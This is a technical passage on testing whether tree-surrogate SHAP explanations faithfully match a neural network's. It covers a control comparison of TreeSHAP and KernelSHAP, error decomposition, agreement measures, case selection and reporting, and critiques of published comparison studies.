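Feature grouping is harder to match. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature such as marital status into several columns of zeros and ones. Seldon describes an option that adds up the columns' Shapley values into one number per feature. A direct estimator can instead switch all the columns together, as one player, which generally gives a different answer. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when two columns for marital status and one for employment have all switched to the explained person's values. If each column is a player, each gets ⅓, so marital status gets ⅔ in total. If marital status is one player, it gets ½. Either choice is defensible, but a fair comparison uses the same one for the trees and the network.

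### The runs

1. Run TreeSHAP on the trees for each chosen case.
2. Run the direct estimator on the network several times for each case, with the same background rows but new coalitions each time.
3. Run the direct estimator on the trees, using the coalitions from step 2. This is the control, since TreeSHAP has already given the exact answer for the trees.

The repeats in step 2 need not increase the number of queries. KernelSHAP's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so the average of four runs with 512 coalitions each is about as accurate as one run with 2,048, and their spread shows the noise. Covert and Lee use the same scaling to estimate the noise of a long run from several short ones. However, *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports that this method occasionally gave highly erroneous variances. Pooling the spread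 over many cases makes the noise estimate more reliable.

The background rows need to stay fixed during the repeats. If only the direct estimator received new rows, the resulting variation would look like an error in the tree surrogate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* drew 100 new background rows for each KernelSHAP run on a transformer network. On a credit dataset with ten features, two runs on the same applicant ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. The budget of 1,024 coalitions was enough to cover all those possible with ten features, so the new rows were probably the main cause.

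Repeats measure variance but not bias, so DeepSHAP, whose error is all bias, is a poor reference for this check.

With few features, the analyst can replace step 2 with a calculation over all coalitions. With 100 background rows, ten features require 102,400 queries per case, half as many as a sampled explanation with 2,048 coalitions. Fifteen features require 3.3 million queries, but only 32,768 with a single background row. Using the same single row for this calculation and TreeSHAP also makes the comparison stricter, because errors from different rows cannot cancel out.

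### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let $K_i(f)$ be the direct estimate for the network and $T_i(g)$ the TreeSHAP value for the trees. Let $\phi_i$ be the exact Shapley value under the direct estimator's settings. Then

$$K_i(f) - T_i(g) = \underbrace{K_i(f) - \phi_i(f)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\phi_i(f - g)}_{\text{surrogate error}} + \underbrace{\phi_i(g) - T_i(g)}_{\text{value-function mismatch}}$$

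The mismatch term includes any difference in background rows, scale or grouping, as well as in the treatment of missing features.

| Run or comparison | Part of the gap it isolates |
|---|---|
| Repeated direct estimates on the network | The size of the sampling error |
| Direct estimates on the trees minus TreeSHAP, averaged over runs | Value-function mismatch, once enough runs have averaged out the noise |
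| Direct estimates on the network minus those on the trees, same coalitions | Surrogate error, with reduced noise |
| All coalitions on the network | Surrogate error plus mismatch, with no sampling error |

The third comparison is less noisy because KernelSHAP's estimate is linear in the recorded outputs once the coalitions are fixed. The difference between the two estimates is therefore KernelSHAP's estimate for the residual, which is usually much smaller than the network's output. This requires plain least squares. Covert and Lee note that the SHAP library's implementation can penalize the size of the coefficients, and the analyst should turn this penalty off.

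Sampling more coalitions does not shrink a mismatch. In the earlier example of a tree with outputs 2, 4 and 10, path-dependent TreeSHAP would leave a gap of 1.2 for each feature in the control, however many coalitions KernelSHAP sampled.

The estimate for the network can be inaccurate even when the control result is good, because the network may have stronger interactions than the trees, which would make its estimate noisier. Repeats on the network are therefore also necessary.

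### What a good control looks like

Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* includes a comparison of TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP that can serve as a control. It uses an XGBoost model that predicts income from the Adult census data. Both methods explain the model's log-odds output for the same 100 people, using the same 200 background rows. KernelSHAP runs five times at each of six sample counts, from 50 to 10,000.

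The gap between KernelSHAP's and TreeSHAP's attributions shrinks toward zero as the budget grows, both on average over the features and for the feature where it is largest. If the gap instead levels off above zero, the two methods' settings probably differ. The code averages the five runs before measuring the error, so a single run's error would typically be about twice as large.

The example also shows why we should look at individual cases as well as averages. On 500 people with 1,000 samples each, the two methods ranked the features identically by average importance, but individual attributions differed by up to 0.146 in log-odds.

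Some gaps in a control come from the software. The two methods' baselines differed by 0.5 because TreeSHAP included the model's starting value, XGBoost's `base_score`, in its baseline. This constant doesn't affect the attributions, and Alibi's suggested fix is to set the starting value to 0. But for two of the 500 people, the attributions missed the expected total by 0.58 and 0.84 instead of 0.5, which a constant offset cannot explain. An analyst should investigate such cases before concluding that KernelSHAP's sampling or the surrogate caused them.

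### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has four features, and repeated KernelSHAP runs on it vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each attribution. (With only four features, one would really evaluate all 16 coalitions, but a small table is easier to follow.)

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP on the network | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
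| TreeSHAP on the trees | 0.46 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| KernelSHAP on the trees (control) | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Network estimate minus TreeSHAP | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Control minus TreeSHAP | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network estimate minus control | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0 |

The sums are equal, every sign matches and both methods rank the features in the same order. But the trees give the second feature 0.12 instead of 0.22, or 45% less. Someone reading the trees' explanation would think the first feature contributed almost four times as much as the second, when the network's ratio is less than two.

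The gap of 0.10 is five times the noise, so sampling probably didn't cause it. The control confirms this, since the same estimator came within 0.01 of the exact answer on the trees. The control also rules out a large mismatch in the settings. The remaining difference of about 0.09 is surrogate error.

The fourth feature's gap of 0.03 is only 1.5 times the noise, so the analyst needs more samples to tell whether the trees are wrong. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below 1% of the difference between the largest and smallest attributions, a threshold of 0.005 here. Reaching it would take 16 times as many coalitions, which would help with the fourth feature but is unnecessary for the second.

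*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, adapts this stopping rule to many cases by taking the median across them. The median is sensible for routine explanations, but it can leave up to half of the cases noisier than the threshold allows. For a comparison meant to find individual failures, the analyst should apply the rule to each case.

### Measures of agreement

No single measure is sufficient, because each one ignores something that matters. In the worked example, only the relative squared error reveals a problem:

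| Measure | Result in the example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 0.066 | Which feature is wrong, and large relative errors in small attributions |
| Sign agreement | 4 of 4 | Errors that do not cross zero |
| Overlap of the top two features | 2 of 2 | Order and size |
| Rank correlation | 1 | Size |

Witter and colleagues also used the relative squared error, but here the network estimates replace the true values. Its square root is 0.26, so the gap between the two sets of attributions is about a quarter of the size of the whole explanation. Some of the error comes from noise in the network estimates. With four attributions that each have a standard deviation of 0.02, the relative squared error would average about 0.007 even if the trees were perfect, so the analyst should report that figure beside the 0.066.

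Even when the squared error is small, features with similar attributions can change rank. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the Euclidean distance between attributions from repeated runs on the ten-feature credit data almost never exceeded a random reference level. But the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the method for sampling background rows.

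The overlap between two rankings' top features depends on how many features the analyst counts. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used the top five of seven features for one dataset. Two random rankings of seven features would share 71% of their top five on average and at least 60% in every case, so comparing the top two or three would have been a harder test.

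Rank correlation counts every feature, so swaps among twenty negligible features can lower it as much as swaps among the leading ones. The signs of attributions near zero are also unreliable. It helps to compute rank correlation and sign agreement only for features whose attributions are clearly larger than the noise.

The sizes of the two sets of attributions can be compared directly, because both calculations give Shapley values in the same units. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them considered sizes from different methods not directly comparable, because methods such as LIME and SHAP report different quantities. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. Ignoring size here would miss the main fault in the worked example.

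Comparing averages over a dataset is the most lenient test. Suppose the attribution to cough is 0.10 for one patient and 0.30 for another in the network, but 0.30 and 0.10 in the trees. Both average 0.20, although the trees' attribution is wrong by 0.20 for each patient. Noise in the direct estimates can also make the averages differ when the true attributions are the same. If a feature's true attribution is always zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, its average absolute attribution in the direct estimates will be about 0.016. Agreement on averages supports claims about which features matter overall, but not explanations of individual predictions.

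### Choosing the cases

A random sample of held-out cases shows how often the surrogate fails. If none of 100 random cases fails, the analyst can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below about 3%. Direct estimates for a sample of this size shouldn't take long on a fast network. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, five runs on 100 cases take about 80 minutes.

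Random sampling may miss the places where errors are most likely or most costly, so the analyst should add cases:

- near the decision boundary, where Burger's surrogates fitted worst
- with a large difference between the network's and the trees' outputs
- from small groups that matter to users, such as children
- with unusual values, or close to the edge of the training range.

These are best reported separately, because mixing them with the random sample would make the failure rate look higher than it is. Confident predictions are worth checking too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that explanations usually varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those below 0.1 or above 0.9, but on the ten-feature credit data the pattern reversed for several types of model.

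Before looking at the results, the analyst should decide what counts as a failure, based on how people will use the explanation. If a hospital shows doctors the three leading features, a case might fail when the trees give a different feature in the top three or when one of the three attributions is off by more than a quarter. The gap between an attribution and its direct estimate should also be clearly larger than the sampling noise. With many comparisons, the threshold has to be higher than two standard errors, because in 100 cases with 30 features each, noise alone would push about 140 of the 3,000 gaps past two standard errors.

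### When the check fails

If the control fails, refitting the trees won't help. If adding coalitions keeps shrinking the control gap, the estimator needs more of them, but if the gap levels off, the analyst should look for a difference in the settings. *shapiq* (2024), a Python library, includes precomputed benchmark problems that can help test the estimator itself.

If the control passes and the network's gap is still large, the surrogate is causing it. The easiest fix is often to refit the trees on more hybrid inputs, especially hybrids made from the kinds of cases that failed. The analyst then has to repeat the check on new cases, because the old ones have influenced the training data.

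Where refitting isn't enough, a residual correction can repair individual explanations. The analyst already has what it requires. Adding the difference between the two KernelSHAP estimates to the TreeSHAP values gives

$$\hat\phi_i = T_i(g) + K_i(f) - K_i(g)$$

In the worked example, the corrected attributions are (0.41, 0.21, −0.09, 0.04). The second feature's attribution is again close to its direct estimate, and the attributions still sum to 0.57. The correction assumes matching settings, because a mismatch in $T_i(g)$ would carry over into the result.

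If nearly every case needs correcting, using direct estimates throughout is simpler. If failures occur mainly near the decision boundary, the analyst can correct only the predictions there and keep the trees for the other cases.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* addresses the harder case where the original simulator is too slow for direct SHAP estimates. It compares several surrogates and also recommends rerunning the simulator on selected inputs, which can reveal errors that the surrogates share.

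### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, with a credit-risk model as an example. Its entry on approximation error for that model reads "exact computation; no sampling error". That would be accurate for a deployed tree model but misleading for a surrogate, whose main error is in copying the network. A report on a surrogate should therefore state:

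- the network and the trees, and whether the attributions are in logits or probabilities
- the features, including how the analyst grouped any encoded columns
- the TreeSHAP variant, and the number and source of the background rows
- the trees' fidelity on held-out real rows and on hybrids
- the direct estimator, its number of coalitions and runs, and the noise between runs
- the result of the control
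- how the analyst chose the cases, what counted as a failure and how many cases failed
- the median and worst errors, as well as the average
- any refitting or correction, and the results of the check afterwards.

The checklist also includes a test of whether the attributions depend on what the model has learned. For a surrogate, the analyst can randomise the network's weights, relabel the training rows, refit the trees and compare the new attributions with the originals. If they barely change, the explanation probably reflects the data or the fitting procedure more than the network.

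## What published comparisons have found

Witter and colleagues compared the attributions from their coalition surrogates with the exact Shapley values of four neural networks. The evidence on input surrogates is less direct. Five recent studies compare explanations from models that make similar predictions, or test a surrogate's explanation against a known effect. None computes Shapley values for both a model and trees that imitate it, and three do not train any model to imitate another.

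### Networks and trees trained on the same outcomes

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) argues that models can agree on their predictions but differ in their explanations, and that this difference comes from the type of model. The main experiment used 24 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression at their default settings, and kept the test cases that all five models classified the same way. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values for the same case averaged 0.676 when both were tree models and 0.415 when one was a tree model and the other was logistic regression.

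A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The correlation of 0.509 between networks and trees is less discouraging for tree surrogates than it looks, because two networks agreed only slightly better, at 0.552. The difference of 0.043 is smaller than the variation between the paper's experiments, in which the average for linear and tree models ranged from 0.369 to 0.525. Most of the disagreement between a network and a tree model therefore also appears between two separately trained networks. Thackshanaramana attributes the low agreement between networks to the randomness of their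 training, and acknowledges that it limits the argument about model types.

These models all learned from the true outcomes, not from another model's outputs, so the results support the earlier warning against training a second model on the true outcomes and calling it a surrogate.

Two models that assign the same class label may also agree only weakly. Suppose both approve a loan applicant, one with a score of 0.95 and the other with 0.55, and both give applicants an average score of 0.40. The first model's attributions must add up to 0.55 and the second's to 0.15. The models could easily rank income and debt in opposite orders, and each explanation would be correct for its own model.

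The paper defines models as equivalent only if they agree on every row of the dataset, but its experiment used only the rows on which all five models gave the same label, an average of 68.3% of the test cases. Some of the hybrids used to explain a selected case probably resemble the rows on which the models disagreed.

Thackshanaramana's proof relies on the fact that models with identical outputs have identical Shapley values. It shows that if the true relationship contains an interaction, the gap in attributions between trees and linear models persists even with unlimited data, because a linear model cannot learn the interaction and so converges to a different function. The theorem makes an exception for types of model that can approximate the same functions. The paper applies the theorem to trees and neural networks, but they fall under that exception, because a large enough ensemble of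 deep enough trees can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, and so can a large enough network. A tree surrogate can therefore match the network's attributions, and how well it does so depends on how closely its particular trees fit the network, including on hybrids.

### The perfect result within one class

Thackshanaramana regards a third experiment as the central result. On 20 datasets, it compared an XGBoost model with logistic regression and with a second XGBoost model trained on the same rows with a different random seed. The two XGBoost models had a correlation of 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation from training explains none of the disagreement.

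More likely, the two XGBoost models were identical. Gradient boosting makes random choices when it samples rows or columns, but XGBoost uses all of them by default, so changing the seed would normally change nothing. Logistic regression also scored 1.000 against itself, as expected from a training problem with a single best solution. Comparing the paired models' scores row by row or repeating the experiment with row sampling turned on would settle the question.

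The main experiment gives more realistic figures for models of the same type. The average was 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM, and 0.612 between XGBoost and random forests. Both are far enough from 1 to show that tree models trained on the same outcomes can learn noticeably different functions.

Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the SHAP calculations. The experiment used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, without stating that the background rows, the treatment of missing features or the output scale matched. A check with LIME, which treats every model in the same way, gave a much smaller gap:

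| | Two tree models | Tree and linear model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 24 datasets | 0.676 | 0.415 | 0.261 |
| LIME, 5 datasets | 0.658 | 0.580 | 0.078 |

Agreement between trees and linear models rose, but agreement between trees barely changed. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME reduces the differences between model types because it fits a linear model around each case. A mismatch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP would produce the same pattern, and the five datasets may not be typical of the 24. Running KernelSHAP on all five models would help tell these possible causes apart.

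The disagreements can still matter in practice. For 200 people in the Adult census data, XGBoost's leading features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor checking these features for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression. But values in the relationship column such as "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex as well as their marital status, so two models can get much the same information from different columns.

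The paper also proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that agree on the prediction. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these percentages, so they may not carry over to other data. An analyst could use the score to compare several surrogates of one network.

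### Lower agreement in face recognition

*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) reported even lower correlations between a network and tree models. The models predict the similarity score that a face-recognition system will give two photographs, using about 70 measurements of each, such as age, image quality and hair colour. They predict quantiles of the score instead of its average. For two photographs of the same person (a genuine pair), the 1st percentile is the score that only 1% of comparable pairs fall below. Very low scores matter because they can lead the system to reject the right person.

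Therezien and colleagues trained a neural network, a LightGBM model and a second gradient-boosting model separately. They averaged each feature's absolute SHAP value over the data and compared the resulting rankings. For genuine pairs the rank correlations were:

| Models compared | 1st percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Network and LightGBM | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Network and gradient boosting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
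| LightGBM and gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.83 |

For pairs of photographs of different people (impostor pairs), the network's correlations with the tree models (between 0.21 and 0.36) were lower than the tree models' correlations with each other (0.72 and 0.84).

The network fit the data better than the tree models on genuine pairs. It reduced the prediction loss by 33.4% and 37.4% compared with always predicting the same quantile, while the tree models reduced it by between 25.2% and 31.3%. The gap was smaller on impostor pairs, where the network reduced the loss by 22.3% and LightGBM by 22.1% at the 99th percentile. Models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions, and the study does not report how closely the models' predictions matched.

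Correlations near 0.2 are surprisingly low, because comparing averages is usually a lenient test. The models used the sum and the absolute difference of each measurement for the two photographs, around 140 features in total. Many are near duplicates, including two estimates of age, two records of whether someone wears glasses and several descriptions of beards. Models can divide importance among near duplicates in many ways, and changes in the order of the many minor features can also lower the rank correlation. The models agreed better on the most important features, and the age difference and the combined image quality ranked highly in all three.

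Some combinations of these features cannot occur. The data records hair colour in eight yes-or-no columns, and if exactly one is "yes" for each photograph, only eight of the 256 combinations appear. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) study how to split a model with yes-or-no inputs into contributions from each subset of features. Their decomposition is unique when every combination occurs. When some never occur, they have to add a penalty to the fit to select one decomposition, and they note that no standard rule identifies the best. They report strong alignment with SHAP for both tree ensembles and neural networks, but they fit a regression on subsets of features rather than a tree surrogate.

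In the face-recognition study, the two tree models agreed with each other far more closely than either agreed with the network. Agreement between a LightGBM surrogate and an XGBoost surrogate is therefore weak evidence that either describes the network.

### Similar outputs with similar explanations

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* provides more encouraging evidence from surrogates for a simulation of residential segregation. The simulation has five inputs, including population density and how intolerant people are of different neighbours. The researchers ran it five times at each of 200 settings, then trained 16 kinds of model on 50 settings and tested them on the other 150. The models included random forests, gradient-boosted trees, two neural networks and TabPFN.

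The researchers compared explanations using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engines use to score rankings. The usual calculation ranks the features by their importance in one model and adds up the other model's absolute SHAP values, dividing the value in position $j$ by $\log_2(j+1)$ so that later positions count for less. It divides this total by the largest total any order could give. The researchers averaged the scores obtained with each model supplying the order.

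With only five features, NDCG can be fairly high even when two models rank the features very differently. Suppose one model's absolute SHAP values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other model ranks the features in reverse order. NDCG is then 7.42/10.27 = 0.72, although the rank correlation is −1. NDCG also ignores the signs of SHAP values. The researchers therefore added the ordinary correlation between SHAP values and a rank correlation between their absolute values.

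They then tested whether models with similar outputs also had similar explanations. Each of the 120 pairs of models had one number for the similarity of its predictions and another for the similarity of its SHAP values. They used a Mantel test to correlate the two sets of numbers and compare the result with correlations obtained by repeatedly shuffling the models' labels in one set. The correlation was about 0.85. Across all the measures they compared, correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.92.

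The explanations did not group by model type. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees fell into different groups, and the random forest's explanations resembled those of TabPFN, a neural network. The random forest's group also contained a Gaussian process, a radial basis function model, and linear and quadratic regressions. These six models were all among the eight most accurate for one of the simulation's two outputs, so accuracy may have affected the explanations more than model type did.

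We would expect this from the residual identity, because the researchers chose the inputs and spread the settings evenly over each one's whole range. The five inputs were therefore nearly independent, so a hybrid of two settings looked like any other setting. A surrogate that matched the network's outputs on the test data would also match them on hybrids. The face-recognition data and most other observational data lack this property.

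Even so, the study compares surrogates only with one another, because its researchers thought calculating SHAP values directly from the simulation would take too much computation. With five inputs and a single background row, however, there are only 32 coalitions, and running each five times takes 160 simulation runs. The study's 1,000 runs took about a day and a half, so one calculation, exact except for the remaining simulation noise, would have taken about six hours. Six such calculations would have taken no longer than producing the original dataset, and would have shown whether the surrogates that agreed with one another also agreed with the simulation.

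### A known effect in retail forecasts

Another way to test an explanation is to add an effect of known size to the data and see whether the attributions recover it. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, two researchers at Amazon Web Services used this test on a LightGBM surrogate for AutoGluon, a system that combines statistical models and neural networks to forecast sales. The data covered 70 store-department combinations at Walmart, with 1,913 days for training and 28 days to forecast.

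The researchers added an artificial price that changed demand by a known amount. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 lowers its demand by 10 units. After retraining the surrogate on the modified data, they compared its SHAP values for price with the known effects and found a correlation of 0.961.

This shows that LightGBM and TreeSHAP can recover a clear effect from the data used to train the trees. Several other questions remain open:

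- The correlation would be the same if every SHAP value were half the correct size. The researchers note that the two scales differed in their plot.
- The test covers one feature's main effect. The researchers themselves advise caution about interactions and about the original features.
- An artificial price may have no close substitute among the other features, so the test says little about how the surrogate divides credit between correlated ones.
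- The known effect describes the modified data. Without Shapley values for AutoGluon, the test cannot show whether AutoGluon relied on price in the same way as the trees.

As with Hemenway and Wolfe's essay graders, a direct comparison would be difficult because the surrogate and AutoGluon did not receive the same set of features. The surrogate used features that the researchers had constructed for the explanation, such as recent averages and seasonal components.

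The researchers in the study used each sales series' frequency spectrum to measure how regular it was, and found that the surrogate copied AutoGluon more closely on regular series. Fidelity fell markedly for series that were barely more predictable than random noise. Items sold anywhere from about 12 to 1,180 units a week, so with a shared baseline, an item's attributions would mainly reflect its overall sales volume. The researchers avoided this by standardising the forecasts for each series before fitting the trees.

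Their optional final step is less convincing. It multiplies all of a case's SHAP values by one factor so that they add up to AutoGluon's forecast minus the baseline. The researchers say this scaling has no theoretical support. In the earlier worked example with four features, the network's and the trees' attributions both summed to 0.57, so the factor would be 1 and the 45% error in the second feature would remain.

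### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

The same question arises when researchers study an open language model to learn about a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. For each question, they recorded the log-odds of the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. The changes agreed less well than the log-odds for every pair.

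Part of the high agreement on predictions arose because both models tended to give the correct answer. The squared correlation between Llama 3-8B's and GPT-4o's predictions was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. The models often agreed on whether the answer was yes or no, but agreed less on how confident to be. Chlenski and colleagues report that the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions narrows when they take the correct answer into account, and reverses when both models answer correctly. An analyst using a tree surrogate for a classifier should likewise measure fidelity within each predicted class.

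Attributions can also agree less well than outputs because they are differences between outputs. Suppose a target model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and a surrogate adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between their outputs is about 0.92. Now suppose the changes in the target's output from removing a sentence have a standard deviation of only 0.4. If the surrogate's errors before and after the removal are independent, its error in the change has a standard deviation of about 0.42, and the squared correlation between the two models' changes is only 0.47. The same problem affects tree surrogates whenever a feature's effect is small compared with the spread of the network's outputs.

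Agreement between models can also be misleading if it is on the wrong quantity. The median squared correlation between the open models' attention patterns, which record how strongly a model weights each part of its input, was 0.904. But one model's attention barely predicted how another's output changed when a sentence was removed (median squared correlation 0.005).

These results come from a parallel case and do not measure tree surrogates. Nobody trained the open models to copy the closed ones, and removing one sentence from the full text measures only part of what a Shapley calculation covers, the effect of adding a feature when all the others are already present.

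### How far the results apply to tree surrogates

The studies differ in ways that matter more than their headline correlations:

| Study | Did one model learn from another's outputs? | Relevance to tree surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Thackshanaramana | No | Low for trees fitted to a network, high for trees trained on the true outcomes |
| Therezien and colleagues | No | Low, but a useful warning about near-duplicate features |
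| *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* | Yes, all models learned from a simulation | Moderate when features are independent, low otherwise |
| *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* | Yes, trees learned from a forecasting ensemble | Moderate for one clear main effect, low for correlated features and interactions |
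| Chlenski and colleagues | No | Low, because both the models and the attributions differ |

None of these results gives a typical attribution error for an input surrogate, and a high or low correlation in any of them would not reliably predict the correlation in a new case.

A direct study would not need much computing. For a network with 12 features and a single background row, exact Shapley values take 4,096 queries per case, so 100 cases take 409,600 queries, or about 41 seconds at 10,000 queries per second. A researcher could fit several tree surrogates to the network, some on real rows only and others on both real and hybrid rows, and plot each surrogate's attribution error against its error on held-out hybrids. Repeating this on data with near-duplicate features would show how much the hybrids help.

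The study should also include a second network trained on the same outcomes. If the trees' attributions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the original network's, and the second network's had 0.55, the trees would have captured something specific to the original network, beyond what any accurate model learns from the data. If both correlations were 0.55, the trees would explain the original network no better than the second network would.
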